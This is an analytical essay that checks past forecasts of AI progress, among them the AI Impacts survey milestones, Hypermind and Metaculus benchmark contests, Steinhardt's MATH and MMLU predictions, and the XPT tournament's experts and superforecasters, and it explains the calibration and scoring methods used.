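In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI a 20% chance of producing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. When Planned Obsolescence scored the forecast in August, several people objected that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper unaided. That objection applies less to the survey's milestone, which requires publishable theorems and does not mention writing them up.

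She follows AI closely, had two more years of evidence than the researchers surveyed in 2023, and was forecasting only twelve months ahead, yet she still thought success unlikely. The researchers expected progress in mathematics to be far too slow, but better-informed people made the same mistake much closer to the event.

Two of the survey's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at *every* task by 2047, but gave AI an even chance of solving one long-standing problem only by 2050. People occasionally solve such problems, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to solve them too. Different people answered the two questions, and the human-level question asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, the result suggests that many respondents considered a famous conjecture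 harder than any other task they could name.

### Software and research on AI

The security milestone is the clearest success in software. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The real flaws matter most here because the milestone requires a security flaw in an actual project. The teams had built their systems for this one purpose over two years, but the survey does not rule that out. Of the tasks respondents expected within ten years, they expected this one last.

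Fine-tuning means training an existing model some more on chosen data. PostTrainBench, a test released in December 2025, gives an AI agent ten hours and one high-end processor to improve a small open model. Leading agents raised the models' scores, but on average the results were well below those of the versions tuned by the models' own developers. The milestone requires only some improvement on some benchmark, so the agents easily met it. The forecast was perhaps two or three years too late, a small error compared with those in mathematics.

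Building the payment website was probably feasible well before 2028, though the evidence is indirect. By 2026 coding agents were building ordinary web applications from written specifications every day, and commercial payment services handle the most sensitive part of a transaction, so the site needs only to connect to one correctly. On a related task, Planned Obsolescence judged that a good general-purpose agent could probably turn one paragraph into a simple but sellable story game, but suspected that the games already on sale had needed more human help than that. A demonstration would not show whether the typical payment site is secure enough to trust with customers' money.

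The evidence on AI research itself is more mixed. Replication tasks vary widely in difficulty. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, agents had to rebuild the results of 20 recent papers without the original code, and the best agent met only 21% of the graded requirements. In CORE-Bench, agents are given the code and have to get it running and report the right results. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared it solved in December 2025. The survey question specifies only "a study", with no level of difficulty, so replicating a straightforward paper would be enough. Replicating *any* paper would be a much greater achievement, and respondents may well have had that in mind when they chose 2035.

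Writing a paper is the hardest of these milestones to judge. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the survey's six venues, and one paper scored above the acceptance threshold. Workshops accept weaker work than the main conference does, and Sakana's staff chose which three papers to submit. Later that year ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology, for its main programme. But people had checked the paper's results and tidied the manuscript.

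A generous grader could count that as meeting the milestone, since the paper only has to be good enough for acceptance. A strict grader would object that people checked the work and chose the successful attempt from among many. The milestone also requires the system to start from a research question that a person supplies, so a system that succeeds only when it can pick its own question would fail. The 2042 median already looks too late, but it is not yet clear that AI has met the milestone.

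In a survey that the streaming service Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of listeners failed a test of telling fully AI-generated tracks from human ones, but the song milestone concerns experienced listeners and a particular artist. The 2023 survey asked only whether such a song could be made. Music companies have strong legal reasons not to release a convincing imitation of Taylor Swift, so the absence of one is weak evidence that they couldn't make it.

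### Robots

AI advanced in the physical world as well as in mathematics and software, as the survey's running milestone shows. In April 2025 the winner of Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots took 2 hours 40 minutes, slower than many amateurs. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor covered the same distance in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, while the human record for a 5 km road race is 12 minutes 49 seconds. The robots ran apart from the human competitors, so this was not the race that the survey describes, but the result leaves little doubt that a lab's robot could win such a race at least four years before the median date.

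Robots have made slower progress on manual tasks. In 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics had a robot fold napkins for 24 hours with few errors, at about 60% of human speed. Shirts are harder to fold, and a shop worker also has to pick each garment out of a heap. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had robot arms assemble small brick structures that year, but building any Lego set from a printed booklet is much harder. To wire a house it has never seen, a robot would have to drill, pull cable through walls and meet a building code.

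None of those forecasts is wrong yet. The laundry date is still up to four years off, the Lego date is later, and the wiring date is 2040. So far, only the order of the milestones can be compared. Respondents expected AI to fold laundry before it matched the best Putnam entrants, but the Putnam result came first. They also expected AI to wire a house before it wrote a machine-learning paper or solved a famous problem, but a house-wiring robot now looks further away than either of those.

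Planned Obsolescence's author also scored some organising tasks that need no robot. In August 2026 she thought it unclear whether an AI agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and considered a 100-guest wedding well out of reach. She blamed lapses of reliability and judgement over a long project. Proofs, security patches and race times are easy to check, which helps developers both train and grade a system. She says of her own list that people pick milestones that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. The same is probably true of the survey's list, so its results may exaggerate progress on work in general.

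### How many should have happened by now?

The published results don't include a probability for 2026, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that each milestone had the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

This simple curve fits the survey well where it can be checked. For human-level AI, with a median wait of 24 years, the curve gives an 11% chance within four years, compared with the survey's 10% by 2027. For the automation of every occupation, with a median wait of 93 years, it gives a 10% chance within 14 years, matching the survey's 10% by 2037.

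Over the roughly 3.2 years from October 2023 to December 2026, respondents' forecasts imply about an 8% chance that AI would solve the famous open problem, a 10% chance that it would prove publishable theorems, and a 17% chance that it would replicate a paper. Tasks with a median wait of five years had about a 36% chance. Where a median is known only within a range, I use the midpoint. Adding the chances for all thirteen tasks gives an expected total of roughly three achieved by the end of 2026.

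AI has clearly met five of the thirteen milestones: fine-tuning, the security flaw, the Putnam, the race and, if people did not guide the proof, the unsolved problem. It has probably met four more: the song, the payment website, replication and publishable theorems. If the milestones were independent, the chance of meeting five or more would be about one in eight, which is unremarkable, but the chance of meeting nine or more would be less than one in a thousand. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the four probable cases. However, the milestones were not independent, because better reasoning models helped with most of them, and the thirteen are not a random sample of the 39.

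For the full list of 39 tasks, the same calculation implies that between ten and fourteen should have become feasible by the end of 2026. In June 2023, four months before the survey opened, Alexander had already counted nine of the 32 older tasks as achieved. Unless his rulings were far too lenient, respondents were giving future dates for several things that AI could already do.

The 2023 panel underestimated the pace of progress, as the 2022 panel had with language, but its errors were much larger for tasks it considered remote. Its 2028 forecast for fine-tuning was too late by a few years, and its 2050 forecast for a famous theorem by more than two decades.

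### Their own jobs last

Respondents also ranked four occupations by when machines could do them better and more cheaply than people. They put retail salespeople first, then truck drivers and surgeons, and AI researchers last. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56).

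People may know the hard parts of their own work best. An occupation also includes far more than the tasks on the survey's list. Mathematicians, for example, do more than prove theorems. No result up to December 2026 shows that AI could entirely replace an AI researcher. But the tasks where AI most exceeded the forecasts, especially in mathematics, came from the kind of work that these respondents thought safest.

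Respondents had some evidence for earlier dates. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Grace and colleagues also asked how far each area had come towards human-level performance, and extrapolated each person's estimate linearly. On that basis, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, five years sooner than the same survey's forecast for human-level AI. The linear extrapolation does not account for the acceleration that most respondents had reported.

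## Paid benchmark contests and crowd forecasts

AI Impacts offered its 2023 respondents $50 each, regardless of accuracy. Hypermind pays for accuracy, and Steinhardt's contest asked for predictions of scores on fixed benchmarks, which are far less open to dispute than the survey milestones. The contestants still did badly in the first round, which ended in June 2022. Forecasters outside Hypermind did much better in the second round a year later, although at least one later account describes that round as another failure.

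### The June 2022 results

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked Hypermind's forecasters to predict the state of the art on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. The fourth measures how often a system correctly labels small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after an adversary has altered them slightly to fool it.

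Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the contest, probably under the $147,180 contract that it lists in *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021). The prizes totaled $30,000 over four years, but only $3,000 of that was for 2022. With six questions, including two about computing power, and 60 to 70 participants, the average participant stood to win about $8 per question in the first year. Steinhardt later wondered whether this was enough to make people try.

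| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges, while the other two were within the ranges but towards the edges. If the four questions were independent, two or more results would fall outside a calibrated crowd's ranges about one time in twenty. Steinhardt found it worrying that robustness to adversarial images had improved more slowly than expected while abilities had improved faster. A four-point shortfall on one benchmark, within the expected range, is weak evidence for that pattern.

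The unlucky timing of Minerva, the Google model that set the MATH record, explains only the error in the 2022 forecast. The same forecasters had predicted 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

In 2021, Steinhardt thought these forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. He wrote that a system that solved more than half of the problems would impress him, and that 80% by 2028, which the crowd's trend implied, seemed "wild" to him. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did, and recalls someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he knew of no researchers who had registered forecasts, so this is only his impression.

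Hypermind's software may have made the crowd look more confident than it was, because it capped how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, had complained about the cap at the time. He later estimated a 40% chance that, without it, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH record in 2026, with no limit on the range it could enter. Minerva's score reached the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast four years before the date it was for.

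### How Minerva raised the MATH record

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, Steinhardt analyzed Minerva to see how much more progress the same methods could produce. Google had built Minerva from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), by training it further on technical papers and web pages. Google kept the formulas in this text, which had often been filtered out of earlier collections of web text.

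Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It attempted each problem many times, and the most common final answer counted as its response. Because wrong attempts can lead to many different answers, the correct answer tends to be the most common one even when most attempts fail.

Voting alone added almost 17 points to Minerva's score. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast. Model size mattered less, as a version with 62 billion parameters scored only 7 points lower than the full model.

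In August 2021 forecasters had seen only a few attempts at MATH, none of which used step-by-step reasoning or voting. One reader of Steinhardt's results argued that the forecast range should therefore have been much wider, because nobody knew what a serious attempt would achieve. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. He admitted that he was arguing in hindsight.

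### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt criticised his field for not registering forecasts, then made his own in a one-hour meeting with his research group. They used several approaches to forecast progress on MATH.

The forecast started with the chance that a year would bring neither a language model that set broad new records nor a major paper on mathematical ability. Six such models had appeared since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If releases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. Steinhardt guessed that major papers on mathematical ability appeared about 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised it to 12% because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and because the builders of a new model might not test it on the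 MATH benchmark.

They also extrapolated from the record score, which had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. Steinhardt calculated the average rise as 2.9 percentage points a month, enough to reach 85% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71% for the same date. The monthly rate was somewhat artificial because nearly all of the rise had come from one model on one day.

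He listed the likely technical improvements one by one and added them up, which gave a median gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried to raise the score. That gain would also bring the score to 71%. Minerva's mistakes also suggested room for such a gain. The group estimated that calculation errors accounted for about 15 points of the lost marks and should be easy to fix.

Steinhardt therefore chose a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd's median was 74%. He gave a 10% chance to a result below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%.

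For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on past progress. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%. On the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the exam, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%, so a model with the strengths of both would score about 74.2% overall. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would build one. He then added a year of progress, at three-quarters of the historical speed, to the combined model's score and got 85%. After allowing for more cautious estimates and the chance that no new model would appear, he put his median at 82%.

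A forecast that started from the actual record would have been 78%. His method arguably counted some of the coming year's progress twice, because nobody had built the combined model yet, but it brought his forecast closer to the result.

### Who did well in the second round

OpenAI's GPT-4 raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, which fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached 69.6% on MATH using a version of GPT-4 with further training. That result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH.

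| Forecaster, summer 2022 | MATH median | Error | MMLU median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 3.4 too high | 82% | 4.4 too low |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | 4.4 too high | 83% | 3.4 too low |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 5.5 too low | 72.5% | 13.9 too low |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, though their combined errors on these medians are identical. He had moved his MATH forecast two points toward the crowd's, which made it less accurate. He also compared both forecasts with those of the 2022 tournament's participants, and ranked the participants between Metaculus and Hypermind.

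The Hypermind medians in the table are from mid-July, and the round stayed open until 14 August. By then Steinhardt had said publicly that 72.5% on MMLU looked too low, given what a combination of existing models could do, but the result still fell far outside the final forecast's range. Google's Flan-PaLM exceeded the July median in October 2022, scoring 75.2% eight months before the deadline.

Nobody has established why Hypermind did so much worse than Metaculus on the same question, even though it had more time. A participant in both Hypermind and the tournament thought Hypermind had less informed traders and a worse interface. He also asked whether the aggregate included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated, which would explain some of the error. The prize money evidently did not make up for these problems.

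Steinhardt gave Hypermind some credit on MATH because its range was narrower than his and still contained the result. But Hypermind missed badly on one of two questions that year, after missing badly on two of four the year before, so its ranges were probably too narrow.

### The itemised reasoning for MATH

A median forecast can be close to the result for the wrong reasons. Steinhardt had published his list of expected improvements in advance, so in *AI forecasting two years in* he could compare each item with what Lightman and colleagues had done. The figures are in percentage points on MATH.

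| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated contribution, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among many answers | 8 easy to imagine, up to 25 | None that counted |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A base model with a better balance of size and training data | 4, if anyone built it | 4 |
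| A larger model | A couple, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

The contributions add up to 18 points, but the record rose by a little over 19. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed happened, at roughly the sizes he had expected, and he counted this as a success. He had overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more data. He had also assumed that each factor could only help, but Lightman and colleagues used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Google's Minerva.

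The largest contribution came from training the model on its own solutions to practice problems, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues did this to make the model write one step per line, so that the steps were easier to check, and not to improve the score. Steinhardt noted that Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a similar procedure to raise a model's score on simpler word problems from 74% to 82%, and he inferred a gain of about 8 points here. He had expected better reasoning, but had been thinking more of better prompts than of further training.

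These estimates deserve limited weight. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so Steinhardt was dividing a known total among causes he could not measure separately. A forecaster who does this after the fact can usually find a division that resembles the original list. It is more reliable to check what the researchers did. They produced a larger and better-trained base model, which he had considered uncertain, but did not add the extra mathematical text he had expected.

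Steinhardt ranked a better selection method (first row of the table) as the most promising improvement. But in the same post he doubted that an effective verifier, a program that judges whether a solution is correct, would be easy to make for problems as varied as those in MATH, and he was unsure whether researchers would seriously try within the year. Lightman and colleagues did try, and their verifier added about 10 points beyond voting. The result did not count because they had trained the verifier on data that the contest's rules did not allow.

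If the excluded result had counted, the record would have been nearly 80%, and the outcome would have been at roughly the 65th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. His forecast would have held up either way, but it would have looked slightly too cautious instead of slightly too bold. The rules let Steinhardt decide ambiguous cases, and he admitted that it was "a bit sketchy" to judge a question he was also forecasting, but the exclusion follows from the published rules.

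Steinhardt drew several lessons for his next forecast. Developers may raise scores with techniques they don't report. They may also leave well-known techniques unused on a particular benchmark because nobody gets round to trying them. For example, GPT-4's official MMLU score involved no step-by-step reasoning, even though the method was public and had improved results elsewhere.

### Did experts keep underestimating progress?

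Some later literature describes the second round as a repeat of the first, which the results do not support. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that "forecasters again underestimated progress" in the contest for 2023, and cite the 41st and 66th percentiles as evidence. The 41st percentile means that Steinhardt had expected *more* progress on MATH than there was, and the 66th is only a mild underestimate.

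Grey and Segerie add that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. That was Steinhardt's impression after the first round, but in 2023 he said the second round had reversed it, with experts doing better than the generalists. He suggested that the earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the new forecasts were formal and some carried a small reward for accuracy.

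Grey and Segerie also cite a more mixed assessment in a 2023 post from Planned Obsolescence. The post said that most people had severely underestimated language models in 2021. Machine-learning researchers' benchmark forecasts seemed to have improved after the 2022 surprises, it said, but many researchers had still failed to foresee what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do outside benchmarks.

The usual summary is right that the Hypermind crowd underestimated progress on both benchmarks again, and that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in the summer of 2022 expected language milestones too late. But Hypermind's crowd were mostly professional forecasters, not AI experts, and the survey asked about different achievements over longer periods. The evidence that experts generally underestimated AI throughout 2021–2023 is therefore weaker than the claim's popularity suggests.

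The second round also does not show that experts had become reliable. Steinhardt is one person, who had just seen a forecast fail publicly and was willing to publish his next one. He acknowledged that experts who volunteer forecasts may forecast better than those who don't. His two results were not independent, since both depended on GPT-4.

### June 2024 and June 2025

Steinhardt does not appear to have published a grading of the last two rounds. The rules for resolving the questions were clear enough. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, for example, they were to resolve like the Hypermind questions, using scores from published papers or official laboratory announcements. But in October 2025, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was still unresolved, although it had closed in June and was due to resolve on 29 August.

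The published scores are enough to unofficially grade the forecasts the Metaculus crowd had made by July 2022. The 2021 column shows how much Minerva changed expectations.

| Question | Hypermind, August 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Unofficial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | 83% | 81% or 91%, depending on the rules |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8%, probably 97% or more |
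| MMLU, June 2024 | – | 88% | About 90% |
| MMLU, June 2025 | – | 93% | About 93% |

The 2024 MATH result is again uncertain because of how answers were selected. In the May 2024 update to its Gemini 1.5 technical report, Google reported a score of 80.6% for a version specialised in mathematics, rising to 91.1% when a scoring model chose the best of 256 attempts. The forecast made two years earlier was about 2 points too high compared with the first score and 8 points too low compared with the second. The second score should count if Google trained the scoring model without the test problems.

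The crowd's 2022 forecast for June 2025 was too low. It expected the best system to solve 88% of the MATH problems, and the actual figure was probably about 97%. The record had already reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, when Barnett's similar question resolved. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model on a sample of 500 MATH problems that many laboratories had begun to use in place of the full set. Reasoning models, which appeared between the June 2024 and June 2025 deadlines, account for most of the late gain.

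The crowd's three-year forecast for MMLU, 93%, was close. It had struck Steinhardt because it implied that one model would match specialists across many subjects. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% in December 2023, and OpenAI's reasoning models had reached 92 to 93% by June 2025. The benchmark's ceiling made the score easier to predict than it looked in 2022. Sarma and colleagues note that after GPT-4 many leading models scored within a few points of each other in the high 80s, so any forecast around 90% was going to be nearly right.

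The crowd also did well over a shorter period. In August 2023, its median forecasts for June 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. The MMLU forecast was almost exact. The MATH forecast was about 2 points too low if Google's higher score counts, or about 8 points too high if it doesn't.

Forecasts improved after 2021 mostly because forecasters had new information. In 2021, they had to judge whether models would be able to solve the MATH problems at all, and both the Hypermind crowd and Steinhardt were far too doubtful. After Minerva solved half of the problems, forecasters had to estimate how quickly models would solve the rest.

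### Metaculus on a wider range of questions

Two popular benchmarks are limited evidence of a crowd's accuracy. Prieto's analysis covers a separate set of forecasts, also with prizes, that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Of 111 questions, 69 had resolved by June 2023. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

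Prieto checked for bias using outcome percentiles. The crowd's forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and papers, which left no overall bias. They were also slightly too high on the economic measures, but chance could explain that difference.

These results are consistent with AI improving quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but Prieto gave reasons to doubt that interpretation. The computing questions relied partly on a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. These mostly run scientific simulations, and some lack the graphics processors that AI uses. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. The crowd may therefore have been too optimistic about quantities that are poor measures of AI progress.

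He measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, which rises with the probability a forecast places near the actual result. A forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely scores 0. About 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored above zero. Their average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus.

Prieto thought the AI questions might be harder than most, or might have attracted less effort despite the prizes. The score also depends on the range of answers the question's writer allowed, and a wide range makes a good score easier to get, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in skill. However, Metaculus reached a similar conclusion in its own review of 152 AI questions. The crowd did significantly better than chance on them, but worse than on the site's questions as a whole.

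Accuracy did not vary clearly with the time between a question's closing and its resolution. Forecasts with about two years to run scored no worse than those with less than one. This is surprising, but the result does not cover much longer forecasts, because the questions that ran for more than six years could not have resolved by 2023. Accuracy also did not improve with more participants, perhaps because every question already had at least 25 and adding more makes little difference.

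When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. If forecasts are calibrated, only one in five of the results that fall below the median should also fall below the 10th percentile. In Prieto's data, more than half did. He looked for near misses among the largest errors, such as a record-breaking paper that came out just before or after a deadline, and found none.

Nearly all of these questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon afterwards. The bias on benchmarks therefore dates mostly from the period of the first Hypermind round, and it is compatible with the smaller errors the Metaculus crowd made on MATH and MMLU after Minerva appeared. An earlier series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias. Those were answered by a mix of the site's best forecasters and AI safety specialists, who averaged a score of 1.77 on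 the 11 numerical questions that had resolved, more than twice the later crowd's score.

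## Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

Metaculus and Hypermind mix all kinds of forecasters, so their results are of little use for judging whether knowing the field helps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions and debated their answers for four months. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

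### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 to study threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the third stage, in which the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. In the last stage, participants saw the arguments of another merged team before making their final forecasts.

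The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For later dates, such as 2100, waiting for the outcome was impractical, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored better the closer they came. Further prizes went to people whose written arguments made other participants more accurate.

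Sources disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The 2025 figures must be right, because a companion post by Hadshar lists answers from 88 superforecasters to a question about AI catastrophe.

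Most of the experts did not specialise in AI. Thirty AI specialists answered that question, nine forecast the date of "advanced AI", and only five forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. In groups that small, one or two people can change the median substantially.

The experts who finished were also an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

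### The probabilities they gave to what happened

After the first questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to four AI results.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
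| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In the first three rows, a figure like 21.4% is most naturally read as the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. Participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, from which this chance can be worked out. For example, a forecaster whose 75th percentile is 85% and whose 95th is 95% has given a 25% chance to scores above 85% and a 5% chance to scores above 95%. If the record turns out to be 90%, halfway between them, she gave about a 15% chance to a result at least that high.

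The MMLU figures fit this reading. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for June 2024 was 90.2%, and Steinhardt calculated in *AI forecasting two years in* that the crowd saw about an even chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. That percentile must therefore have been close to 90%. The record reached about 90%, and 7.2% is close to the 5% chance of a score above a 95th percentile.

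On this reading, the ideal is 50% rather than 100%, because a result exactly at the forecaster's median leaves half the probability above it. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore very good. Their 21.4% on MATH was a moderate underestimate, but this depends on whether Google's higher score of 91.1% counts. Without it, the record was 80.6%, and the experts' median of 80% was almost exactly right. The institute must have used a result well above 80.6%, since otherwise the experts' figure would have been near 50%.

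Sarma and colleagues give a harsher account, writing that Steinhardt found both AI experts and superforecasters underestimating progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. Steinhardt used the phrase "far right tail" about the first Hypermind round. It describes the superforecasters' MMLU forecast in this tournament fairly well, but it doesn't describe any of the experts' benchmark forecasts.

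### From silver to gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, so they did not work under contest conditions.

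A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points. According to the company's statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the students' time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. In 2026, AI systems got perfect scores.

The models that won gold in 2025 scored exactly the 35 points required. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the year's problems happened to suit AI. The five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, no model would have won gold in 2025, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked prudent for another year. But the perfect scores in 2026 suggest that an unlucky set of problems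 could have delayed the result by only about a year.

The Brier scores for this question are (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 for the experts and (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 for the superforecasters. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, so the gap between them looks small. A logarithmic score separates them more clearly. One common version is

Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here, unlike in the version that Prieto used for Metaculus.

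| Probability given to gold by July 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 2.3% as for one of 0.1%, while the logarithmic score keeps rising as the stated probability approaches zero. The two groups' logarithmic scores differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

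The group that gave gold an 8.6% chance, about one in twelve, was closer than the group that gave it 2.3%, about one in 43. That is a modest advantage for a single event, and both groups thought gold was unlikely.

### How much four AI questions can show

Any test for bias should exclude the Olympiad question, because it could be counted by mid-2025 only if an AI had already won gold. Across the other three benchmarks, experts assigned an average probability of 30% to scores higher than the actual results, and superforecasters assigned 12%.

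If the three benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less about one time in 120. If a single surprise determined all three results, those averages would occur 30% and 12% of the time, respectively. The benchmarks were certainly related, since all three measure language models and the same few models set the records. The experts' results are therefore compatible with good calibration. The superforecasters were probably biased towards slow progress, but the evidence for this is weaker than three independent misses would be.

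The comparison between the groups has the same weakness. Experts did better on all four questions, but expecting stronger language models would have improved a forecaster's accuracy on every one, so the results are closer to one independent success than to four.

Some specialists also had information that was not public. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's post, wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before it was public. Another reader objected that prediction markets encourage insider trading, and a third replied that employees and early testers have a duty to keep secrets. Early access to news may be part of expertise in fast-moving fields, but nobody has shown that any expert used such knowledge.

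Steinhardt's comparison, made a year before the deadline, also favoured the experts. He used the Metaculus crowd's updated forecast as a stand-in for the result. The crowd gave the MATH record a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance of exceeding the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. The experts did better despite their narrower ranges because their medians were higher. By the crowd's forecast, however, both groups had been too sure of their upper limits, since a calibrated 95th percentile should have only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

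### What the teams argued

Each team wrote a summary of its members' reasoning, and Hadshar quotes many of these summaries at length. Most of the quotations concern general AI and computing power, not the benchmarks. They include arguments for both low and high forecasts, but because the teams mixed superforecasters and experts by the later stages, it isn't always clear which group made an argument. On AI questions, the superforecasters generally gave lower forecasts than the experts.

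Some teams justified low forecasts by pointing out that AI had often progressed more slowly than predicted. Several mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose past predictions they considered far too bold, and one linked to his list of predictions for 2019. Another team noted that people in a field are usually optimistic about how fast it will move. This kind of reasoning helps superforecasters on other subjects, where they start with how similar predictions have turned out and doubt claims that this time is different.

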